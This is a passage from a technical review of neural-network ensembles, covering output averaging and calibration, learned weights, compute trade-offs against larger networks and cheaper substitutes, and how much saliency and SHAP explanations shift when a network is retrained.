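In another experiment, Ju and colleagues added NIN ("network in network"), which had an accuracy of 86.77%, to the mixed architectures. Accuracy fell from 94.55% to 89.74% when averaging probabilities, and from 94.56% to 92.23% when averaging before the softmax. (The paper's text gives the second drop as 0.23 points, but its table shows 2.33.) Voting lost only 0.20 points. Ju and colleagues attribute the drops to NIN's over-confidence. On three of five sample images, NIN gave the true class a probability of almost 1, whereas VGG and ResNet-32 gave it about 0.232 on all five.

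The published tables suggest another explanation, which Ju and colleagues don't discuss: the outputs of the other networks may have passed through softmax twice. A confident ten-class network gives one class a probability near 1 and the other nine a probability near 0. Applying softmax to those ten numbers gives the top class

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} = \frac{e}{e+9} \approx 0.232$$

and each of the others 0.085. This inference also predicts the networks' log loss. A confident correct answer would cost −ln 0.232 = 1.461 and a confident wrong one 2.461, so the mean should be 1.461 plus the error rate.

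| Network | Error rate | Log loss expected after two softmaxes | Log loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.109 | 1.570 | 1.565 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.082 | 1.543 | 1.544 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.076 | 1.537 | 1.534 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.073 | 1.534 | 1.533 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.060 | 1.521 | 1.524 |
| NIN | 0.132 | 1.593 | 0.578 |

Every network except NIN fits to within 0.005. VGG's reported log loss on its training data is 0.022, which would be impossible if its probabilities never exceeded 0.232, so the second softmax was probably applied only at evaluation.

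If so, NIN was an ordinary network whose probabilities were on a larger scale than the rest. After a second softmax, a network's score for its chosen class exceeds its score for any other class by at most 0.147. Even when five such networks agree, their margins total at most about 0.73, so NIN's choice wins whenever its own margin is larger. The inference also casts doubt on the study's comparison between logits and probabilities. If the stored scores were already probabilities, the "average before softmax" was also an average of probabilities, which would explain why the two versions never differ by more than 0.06 points in any ensemble without NIN.

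The general lesson survives. Plain averaging fails when the members' scores are on different scales, whatever the cause.

### Putting members on one scale

*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for this. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves its chosen classes and accuracy unchanged, but makes the network dominate any average of logits. For example, suppose one network favours class A by 0.5 and another favours class B by 1.5. Their average favours B, but multiplying the first network's logits by ten makes the average favour A. Training encourages logits to grow in this way because larger weights keep lowering the log loss on examples the network already classifies correctly. How much the logits grow depends on the training procedure.

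Calibration is one remedy. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Temperature scaling reduces this error by dividing all logits by a number $T$, chosen on validation data, before the softmax.

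Kumar and colleagues applied temperature scaling to pairs of very different networks, one ordinary and one designed to stay accurate on unfamiliar data, such as satellite images from other regions. Calibrating both networks this way before averaging their probabilities raised mean accuracy across 14 datasets from 89.4% to 90.0% on familiar data and from 73.1% to 74.7% on unfamiliar data.

Calibrating each ensemble member separately is a mistake when the members differ only in their random seed. Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of calibrated members may not itself be calibrated. Suppose the members are right 80% of the time and have an average confidence of 80%. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so its probability for the class it chooses can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. Its average confidence is therefore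 at most 80%. If averaging raises accuracy to 85%, the ensemble is under-confident.

On CIFAR-10, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that giving each network its own temperature improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened the ensemble's. They recommend one shared temperature, chosen to minimise the ensemble's log loss. The shared temperature improved calibration on their image, tabular and text tasks, though often only modestly, and could worsen it on the graph task. It added no significant benefit when they had already used the ensemble's validation loss to decide when to stop training.

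The order of calibrating and combining is a separate choice. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) lists calibrating each member first, doing both together, and combining first. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that a shared temperature worked about equally well before or after averaging. The 2020 paper also describes median pooling, in which a single extreme member has little influence because the method takes the median probability for each class and then rescales the results to sum to one.

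Whether to average logits or probabilities depends partly on how independent the networks' evidence is. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding logits gives the lowest error of any rule if two networks are calibrated, their outputs are independent once the class is known, and all classes are equally common. Under these conditions, with two classes, the networks' odds multiply. If each network gives odds of 9 to 1, the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, whereas averaging their probabilities gives 90%.

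Networks that receive different kinds of input come closer to this condition than networks that differ only in their seed. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) combined audio and video networks on CREMA-D, a small audio-visual dataset. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then uncalibrated ones. On synthetic two-input versions of ImageNet, two-member ensembles had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 with averaged logits and 0.12 to 0.22 with averaged probabilities.

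In two exceptions on CREMA-D, averaging probabilities gave the better-calibrated ensemble. In both, the video network was the weaker member and badly calibrated (calibration errors of 0.34 and 0.47). This is expected from the scale argument, because averaging probabilities limits the influence of a member with inflated logits. Kumar and colleagues also found combining probabilities slightly more reliable than combining logits on unfamiliar data, despite their theorem.

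### Equal or learned weights?

Hauptvogel and Igel compared equal and learned weights on larger ensembles than Ju and colleagues did. For 24 ResNet-110s on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 79.4% with a plain average, 79.3% with a learned weighted average and 79.1% with a vote using learned weights. Across their image and text tasks, learned weights gave accuracy within about 0.1 points of equal weights when every network came from the end of an ordinary training run. Learned weights had no advantage even though the method fitted them on half of the held-out images, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

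Recent comparisons on other data had similar results. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) tested five rules for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays, using AUROC, the chance that a random image with a finding scores higher than one without it. Their most flexible rule, full stacking, predicted each finding from all five networks' probabilities for all 14 findings. It did not beat calibrated averaging in any of six analyses. For the five networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, its AUROC was 0.0015 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0042 lower to 0.0009 higher. Its AUROC was more than 0.02 lower when the networks' probabilities were very small, probably because the penalty on large weights kept stacking from using them properly.

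Recalibration accounts for full stacking's apparent gain in calibration. Plain averaging had a calibration error of 0.397, compared with 0.013 for calibrated averaging and about 0.01 for the fitted rules. A simpler form of stacking, which used only the five probabilities for the finding in question, scored 0.818 on the test images, against 0.814 for the plain average. But plain averaging had scored higher in validation, and Seelaboyina and Khan did not test the difference. The plain average beat the best single network by 0.006, even though one of the five networks in the ensemble had failed during training.

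*Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) combines six machine-learning models on tabular road-crash data. In one comparison, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.657 and stacking with a linear combiner reached 0.658, while XGBoost, a more complex combiner, reached only 0.619. The six models' predictions were highly correlated, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares averaging, voting and learned combiners as ways to combine several output layers on image networks, and no method was consistently best.

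Learned weights pay when the candidates are uneven. Hauptvogel and Igel added four unfinished versions of each network, saved during training, to their ensembles. With equal weights, the accuracy of the ResNet-110s on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.4% to 78.0%, while learned weights kept it at 79.3%. Their method looks at pairs of members. It minimises a bound on the ensemble's error that depends mainly on

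$$\sum_{i,j} \rho_i\, \rho_j\, L_{ij}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the weight of member $i$ and $L_{ij}$ is the share of held-out examples that members $i$ and $j$ both get wrong. If two members each err on 10% of examples but never on the same ones, equal weights halve the sum from 0.10 to 0.05. If they err on exactly the same examples, no weighting reduces it. A version that considered only each member's own error rate put almost all the weight on one network, as likelihood weighting does. Even the pairwise method mostly prevented harm. With ordinary training, adding the unfinished networks and learning the weights improved on the plain average of the finished ones by 0.3 points at most.

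Automated machine learning routinely produces models of uneven quality, because it tries many kinds of model and settings. To combine such models, the system in *PSEO* (2025) selects them for both accuracy and diversity, stacks them in several layers and tunes the whole procedure. It outperformed competing methods on 80 public datasets.

Learned weights also need validation data, which the members then can't use for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt had the same problem when tuning temperatures and stopping times. They usually got the best results with a small validation set shared by all members, typically 1% to 5% of the data for temperatures. When they held out much more, giving each member its own validation set helped on the graph and tabular tasks. Each member shared one half of its set with one neighbour and the other half with another. Every example was then used to train some of the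 members, and pairs of members could still be evaluated on data neither had trained on.

Weights fitted to one kind of data may not suit another. When Kumar and colleagues tuned the weights of their pairs for accuracy on familiar data, the tuned ensembles did about as well on that data as calibrated averages with equal weights. On unfamiliar data, the tuned ensembles reached only 72.1%, compared with 74.7% for the equal-weight averages. Equal weights are therefore a sound default for independently trained networks of one design, if none failed in training, and for networks of different designs once their scores are on one scale. Learning the weights is worthwhile when the candidates include many weak or redundant models and the validation data resemble the data the ensemble will be used on.

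## When does an ensemble beat one larger network or a cheaper substitute?

An ensemble of M networks takes about M times as much computation to train and run as one network, and M times as much memory to store. The gains described so far come from comparing ensembles with their own members. But the same total computation could be used for one larger network, so the fair comparison is between the ensemble and that larger network.

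Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. In most layers, FLOPs grow with the square of the width because every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, so a network twice as wide needs about four times as many. An ensemble may still finish sooner than a single network with the same FLOPs, because its members can run in parallel on separate processors.

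### Image classifiers at equal cost

Two Google studies from 2020 found that, for the same amount of compute, ensembles tend to beat single networks when the networks are large and lose to them when the networks are small.

In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10. Eight narrow networks reached 95% accuracy with 80 million FLOPs per image. A single network four times as wide needed 150 million to reach the same accuracy, which is roughly what the square rule predicts (16 units of compute against 8). On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, which are numbered from B0 upwards by size. Two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer FLOPs, but ensembles of B0 networks were far less accurate than B1 for the same FLOPs. The researchers left out the specialised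 data augmentation that EfficientNet's designers had used, to see the effects of overfitting more clearly. This probably favoured the ensembles, since large networks overfit most.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, compared larger EfficientNets on ImageNet:

| Model | FLOPs per image (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One B5 | 10.3 | 83.3% |
| One B6 | 19.1 | 83.7% |
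| Two B5s | 20.5 | about 84.1% |
| One B7 | 37 | 84.1% |

The pair of B5s uses slightly more compute than a B6 and is about 0.4 points more accurate. It matches B7's accuracy with 45% fewer FLOPs. But ensembles of MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, needed more FLOPs than a single MobileNetV2 of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because averaging reduces variance but not bias, so it helps large networks, whose errors come mainly from variance, more than small ones, whose errors come mainly from bias.

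Many images don't need every member, so Wang and colleagues also tested cascades. A cascade runs one network and stops if the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it runs the next network, averages the logits so far and checks again. A cascade of one B3 and three B5s matched B7 with 5.4 times fewer FLOPs on average, because it stopped after the B3 on 67.3% of images and used all four networks on only 5.5%. The most difficult images still required about 33 billion FLOPs each. Part of the reduction comes from stopping early, not from combining different networks. A single B6, run again at higher resolution only on images where its confidence was low, also matched B7 and used 22.8 billion FLOPs on average.

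In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) matched models by performance instead of compute. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better). For each test image, they then calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81, about what one would expect from two equally good ensembles, so the larger network mostly improved the same predictions as the ensemble.

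The study also tested whether ensembles have a special advantage on unfamiliar images. Across more than 200 existing single networks, accuracy on the original test set largely determined accuracy on a new one. The ensembles followed the same relationship, so they did better on unfamiliar images only to the extent that they did better on familiar ones.

These experiments show that a larger network can replace an ensemble, but they don't show that it needs less compute. By the usual naming convention, a WideResNet-18-4 is four times as wide as a ResNet-18 and needs about 16 times as many FLOPs, while the ensemble needs four times as many. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

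### Language models and scarce data

The most recent comparisons at equal compute use language models, and the outcome depends on whether training text is scarce. Language models are also classifiers, with a stretch of text as input and the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as classes. Researchers report their log loss per token in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. Repeating the text too often or enlarging the network too much made the loss rise again, unless they used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay. With weight decay tuned for each size, a single network kept improving as it grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A curve fitted to these results levels off at a loss of 3.43.

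Averaging the logits of three networks with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, while the fitted curve predicts about 3.49 for a single network with 900 million parameters. The estimated limit as more networks are added to the ensemble was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when Kim and colleagues trained the members with more passes over the data and less weight decay than is best for a single network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that weaker weight decay worked better for ensemble members on three of their four tasks. The limits are extrapolations, though the one for single networks varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

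Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained four networks on 100 million tokens and compared them, at equal cost, with one network twice as wide. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 nats lower, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher (as a geometric mean). Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the expected squared error of M averaged networks is

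$$L_M = C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{M}$$

$C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one network, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two networks' errors on the same input. The formula is the earlier one for correlated members, with the shared bias included. In the case analysed, repeated training on the same data makes $C_{\text{self}}$ grow without limit while $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded. Averaging therefore removes the errors that grow late in training.

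Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, estimated how large the training budget must be before an ensemble is worthwhile. For $U$ tokens of unique text, they found that at least two members are the best choice once the total training computation exceeds about

$$C_2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^4 \times U^{1.9} \text{ FLOPs}$$

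For 100 million tokens, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a third at about 8 × 10¹⁹. These are large amounts of computation for so little text. Following the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, with one pass over the data, would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, roughly 1/7,000 of the first threshold. Doubling the text raises that threshold almost fourfold. Until the threshold is reached, extra computation is better used for a larger network or more passes over the data. After that, the best network size and number of passes almost stop growing, and most of the extra computation goes into new members.

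When training text is plentiful, a single network still usually outperforms an ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles of two or three language models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or used the same training compute. Most ensembles had higher loss than the single models, but the gap generally narrowed as the networks grew.

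Their analysis compares two gains that shrink with size. The loss of a network with $N$ parameters contains a term $aN^{-\alpha}$, so making it M times larger lowers the loss by $aN^{-\alpha}(1 - M^{-\alpha})$. Training M networks instead lowers the loss by the ensemble's spread, the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, which is roughly $cN^{-\gamma}(1 - 1/M)$. The ensemble wins when

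$$cN^{-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) > aN^{-\alpha}\left(1 - M^{-\alpha}\right)$$

In one family of models, α is 0.253 and γ is 0.162. Making the networks ten times larger then reduces the benefit of further enlargement to 56% of its previous value, but the benefit of ensembling only to 69%. If both trends continue, ensembles must eventually outperform single larger networks.

It's hard to predict the network size at which an ensemble will overtake a single network. Solving the inequality for $N$ raises the ratio of the two gains to the power 1/(α − γ), which is about 11 for this family, so a 10% error in the ratio would change the predicted size almost threefold. Some ensembles did overtake single networks on specialised material such as chess games and sheet music, where the members disagreed more.

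Image and tabular classifiers usually train for many passes over a fixed set of labelled examples, which is closer to the scarce-data case, so the language results are relevant to them. But we can't use those results to determine the budget at which an ensemble of credit models, for example, would become worthwhile.

### Sharing part of the training run

Substitutes for a deep ensemble save resources by sharing something among the members. The following table gives the approximate resources each substitute needs, as multiples of what one network needs.

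| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | Architecture and training data |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | M | M | One training run |
| Dropout at prediction time | 1 | 1 | M | All weights, with different units switched off |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 to M | About 1 | M, in one parallel pass | One weight matrix per layer |
| Model soup | M fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 | A pretrained starting point |

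*Snapshot Ensembles* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) describes how to get all the members of an ensemble from one training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, starts high and falls almost to zero, so the network settles into a solution. The program then saves a copy of the weights, raises the learning rate again to push the network away from that solution, and repeats the cycle. Saving each copy at the end of a cycle should avoid the problem Ju and colleagues had with copies saved during an ordinary run, where the early copies were much less accurate than the final network. But each cycle starts with the weights from the previous one, so the members are not independent.

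Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of a shared history in a related method, late branching. They trained one small language model for a while, made copies of it, and trained each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of the spread that was lost followed

$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. By this formula, sharing the first 2.5% of training loses 17% of the spread, sharing 12.5% loses 34%, and sharing half loses 63%. Early training therefore matters far more for diversity than its length suggests, and branching late saves computation mostly by giving up what makes an ensemble useful.

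The loss was greater for LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices. Pairs of LoRA models had one-quarter to one-half as much spread as pairs of full copies branched from the same point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that others have reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification. However, the ensembles in that comparison also shared one pretrained network, so the comparison could not show how much diversity independent pretraining would have added.

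### Sharing weights

Engineers normally use dropout only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on for predictions, which turns one network into many slightly different ones. The program runs the same input several times, switching off a new random set of units each time, and averages the outputs. This method requires no more training or storage than one network, but the resulting networks are all variations on a single solution.

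BatchEnsemble gives each member a little more freedom. The factors with which member $i$ rescales a layer's shared matrix $W$ form two vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each row and each column has one factor. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four independent networks need 1,048,576 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 266,240.

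The saving restricts what the members can learn. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, for example, if a member's factors double the first of the four shared weights and leave the second and third unchanged, they must halve the fourth. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that BatchEnsemble can produce almost none of the weight combinations available to a deep ensemble. Its members may still behave differently, since even a restricted set of weights can produce quite different functions.

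The full results of their CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18 are averages over five seeds. Each ensemble had four members, or four passes with dropout.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Divergence between members | Parameters (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | 11.17 | 15 min |
| Dropout at prediction time | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 11.17 | 18 min |
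| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 11.22 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 44.71 | 75 min |

Dropout gave about a third of the deep ensemble's improvement in log loss with almost no extra training compute, but it didn't improve accuracy. On heavily corrupted images, however, its accuracy was 57.8%, about the same as the deep ensemble's 57.5% and above the single network's 55.8%. The deep ensemble still had the best log loss there, at 1.68, compared with 2.05 for dropout and 2.55 for the single network.

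BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time, because every member processed every image. A faster version divides each batch among the members, so each processes only a quarter of it per step. In convolutional layers, BatchEnsemble's factors usually rescale whole feature maps. When Zamyatin and colleagues applied factors within each small filter instead, the divergence between members rose to 0.010, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

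They suspect that much of the gain reported in the BatchEnsemble paper came from greater network capacity rather than ensembling. Their own experiment didn't compare the deep ensemble with one network of 45 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble was the best use of its parameter budget.

Weight sharing has worked better on tabular data. *TabM* (2024) by Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko adapts BatchEnsemble to multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without convolutions. One model with mostly shared weights makes many predictions for each row of a table and averages them. The researchers train all members together and use the performance of the average to decide when to stop. Across a large collection of public datasets, TabM was more accurate than ordinary perceptrons and than conventional deep ensembles of them. Its individual members were weak and overfitted, but their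 average was strong, and the shared weights seemed to limit overfitting. Sharing weights therefore does not always make members nearly identical. The two studies differ in data, architecture and training procedure, any of which may explain the contrast with the CIFAR-10 experiment.

### Averaging weights into one network

The methods so far all compute several predictions for each input, but a model soup, introduced by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues in *Model soups* (2022), computes only one. To make a soup, you fine-tune several copies of a pretrained network with different settings, then average their weights number by number. The greedy version tries the copies in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one only if it doesn't make the soup less accurate. The finished soup is a single network that takes the same storage and computation per prediction as any one of the copies.

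Averaging weights doesn't work for networks trained independently from different seeds. Suppose one network's first hidden unit detects wheels and its second detects headlights, while another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks may be equally accurate, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond to a blend of wheels and headlights. Fort and colleagues observed a region of high loss on the straight line between independent solutions, and the averaged weights lie on that line. Fine-tuned copies usually stay close enough to their common starting point to avoid that region.

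A soup therefore depends on similarity between its members, which deep ensembles are designed to avoid. Averaging the members' probabilities guarantees a log loss no worse than the members' average, but a soup lacks this guarantee because it averages weights instead of outputs. However, a soup has only one set of gradients to explain, and a later section covers whether averaging weights also makes explanations more stable.

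## How much do explanations change when a network is retrained?

In experiments, retraining a network has sometimes left its explanations almost unchanged and sometimes made them nearly unrelated to the old ones, even when accuracy stayed the same. The size of the change depends on the data, the model and how researchers compare explanations. Large changes are possible because networks that make similar predictions can have very different gradients.

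### Identical labels, different gradients

Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can agree on the label of every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a two-class network predicts the positive class when its score is above zero. Take any other function $g$ of the same inputs that is continuous, bounded and has a gradient except at kinks. Then a second classifier exists that agrees with the network on every label, but has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except within ε/2 of the decision boundary, where ε can be as small as you like.

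The proof builds this classifier in three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into regions in which the original network gives only one label.
2. In each positive region, shift $g$ up until its lowest possible value is a small positive number $c$. In each negative region, shift it down until its highest possible value is $-c$. The sign of the score now matches the original label everywhere, and adding a constant doesn't change a gradient.
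3. The score now jumps at the boundary. To remove the jump, multiply the score inside the strip by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from the input to the boundary. This factor falls from 1 at the edge of the strip to 0 at the boundary, so the score becomes continuous and keeps its sign.

The complete formula is

$$\hat h(x) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{2d(x)}{\epsilon}\right)\times\begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{if the label is positive}\\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{if the label is negative}\end{cases}$$

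For example, suppose a bank's network approves everyone with an income above 50,000. Let $g$ depend only on the applicant's shoe size and range from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be 0.1. The new score is $g$ + 0.1 for incomes above 50,000 and $g$ − 1.1 for incomes below. Every decision still depends on income alone, but saliency attributes it entirely to shoe size unless the applicant's income is almost exactly 50,000.

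Saliency is correct here, because a small change in income has no effect on this applicant's score. Integrated gradients can give a better answer if the baseline is an applicant the bank rejects. The path from the baseline to the input then crosses the strip, where the score rises steeply with income. If both applicants have the same shoe size, income gets all of the credit. With an approved applicant as the baseline, the path may never cross the strip, in which case income gets no credit.

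The theorem shows that two classifiers can assign the same labels but have different gradients. The proof constructs the second classifier by formula instead of training it, so the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such pairs. Black and colleagues mention work by Anders and colleagues that deliberately creates similar models with different gradient-based explanations. Experiments are needed to find out whether this also happens by accident.

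### Measurements on seven datasets

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets, changing only the initial weights. They also trained equally large sets of networks that differed only in which one training example was left out. For each tabular dataset, they drew 24 networks at random and compared the saliency of all 276 pairs on the same test inputs. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

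| Dataset | Training examples | Hidden layers | Same input, new seed | Same input, one example removed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 7,950 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | under 4,819 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 22,500 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult (income) | 14,891 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

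These figures are for single networks. Averaging over several networks raises them, as the next section describes. Accuracy hardly varied. When one example was missing, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points on every dataset except German Credit, where it was 1.2 points. But removing one applicant from the German Credit data changed the explanations more than using a new seed did on Adult.

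The last column is a baseline that shows how similar a network's explanations of different inputs are, using the networks from the seed comparison. Without it, explanations could look stable only because a network explains every input in the same way. In the linear credit model of the first section, for example, the gradient is the same list of weights for every applicant, so the explanations of any two applicants have a correlation of 1. On Adult, the baseline is only 0.09, so the explanations are specific to each person, and the correlation of 0.83 means that they mostly stay the same after retraining. On Seizure, two networks' explanations of the same recording are hardly more similar (0.32) than one network's explanations of different recordings (0.29).

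The Seizure networks also come close to the situation in the theorem. The 24 networks disagreed on only 6% of the test recordings, but on average they shared 12% of their five most important features. On German Credit, the networks shared 27%, or 1.35 features out of five. By comparison, one network's explanations for two different applicants shared 20%, and choosing features at random from the dataset's 61 input columns would give 8%.

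On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the conclusion depends on how the maps are compared:

| Measure | Same picture, new seed | Different pictures, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 agreement | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Pearson correlation (uses values instead of ranks) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Structural similarity | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The explanation depends at least partly on the picture, as measured by top-5 agreement. Under structural similarity, though, a map's appearance is easier to predict from the network that produced it than from the picture it explains.

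Explanations were much more stable on the other image dataset, of colorectal cancer tissue, with a structural similarity of 0.82 between seeds and a baseline of 0.18. Its networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so a new seed presumably changed only a small part of the initial weights. This probably explains much of the stability, and we can't infer from the result how stable explanations would be if the whole network were retrained from random weights.

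### Initial weights, batch order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues used their pools of 100 networks to separate the sources of randomness. They trained plain networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms) and ResNet-20s on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of four attribution methods, they measured how many of the k most important features two networks shared, with several values of k from 5% to 25% of all features. They compared explanations only when both networks predicted the same class, so differences in prediction can't account for the disagreement.

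On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most. Networks that differed only in batch order or dropout pattern agreed more. Changing everything at once reduced the overlap about as much as changing the initial weights alone. Fort and colleagues found that initial weights also contributed more than batch order to the diversity of predictions.

Changing the initial weights also caused the widest spread in accuracy. On spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points with different initial weights and 0.8 to 1.2 points with different batch orders or dropout patterns. As a result, fewer of the networks with different initial weights came close enough to the best one to count as equally good, but those that did varied more in which features mattered. The number of equally good networks in a pool is therefore a poor guide to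 how much their explanations vary.

On images, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn some of the same visual features from any seed. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 input contains about 307 numbers. But the average chance overlap is 10% for any input size, so this can't explain a higher average overlap. Each type of data had its own type of network, so their experiment can't separate the effects of data and architecture.

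Watson and colleagues (2022) found similar results when they compared networks with identical architectures on health data. According to Apicella and colleagues' summary, SHAP and integrated-gradients explanations varied significantly with training choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Watson and colleagues also measured the quality of the explanations to separate differences between the networks from faults in the explanation methods. Their results suggest that the networks had learned different representations of the same data.

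### How much of the change comes from the explainer?

Gradients always give the same explanation for a fixed network and baseline, so the differences between seeds in the experiments above come from the networks. Practical versions of SHAP add randomness of their own. To estimate the expected output when a feature is absent, the program fills in that feature with values from a sample of other rows, called the background. The explanation therefore changes with the sample, even for the same network and input.

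If $m$ is the trained model and φ the attribution of one feature, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \mathrm{Var}_m\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid m]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid m)\bigr]$$

The first part is the variation between networks, and the second is the explainer's sampling noise. Running SHAP ten times on one network with independent samples and averaging divides the noise by ten, but does not reduce the variation between networks.

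In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) either retrained the model and kept the explainer's seed, or kept the model and drew a new background of 100 rows for the explainer. They used decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer's sampling changed them more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. One would expect this pattern if more training data make the models more alike but don't reduce the noise from a background of 100 rows.

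The noise can be considerable. The next table compares pairs of SHAP runs on the same trained FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top-3 features | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

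A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, but in five SHAP runs on the same network, no two runs produced the same three most important features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another.

A larger background reduces this noise but requires more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training rows reduced it to about zero. On German Credit, disagreement remained at about 9% to 13% for the neural networks with most sampling methods, because SHAP has a second source of randomness there. The 16 features have 65,536 possible subsets, and the program used at most 1,024 of them. Hwang and colleagues couldn't control this second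 source with the explainer's seed, so their comparison separates the effects of the model and the explainer less clearly on German Credit than on the other three datasets, which have few enough features for the program to use every subset.

Another remedy is to replace the background with a few representative points found by clustering. This made repeated runs agree much better, but their explanations often differed from a reference that used the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations had different top-3 features from the reference, compared with 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds.

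### Reversed signs in gene-expression models

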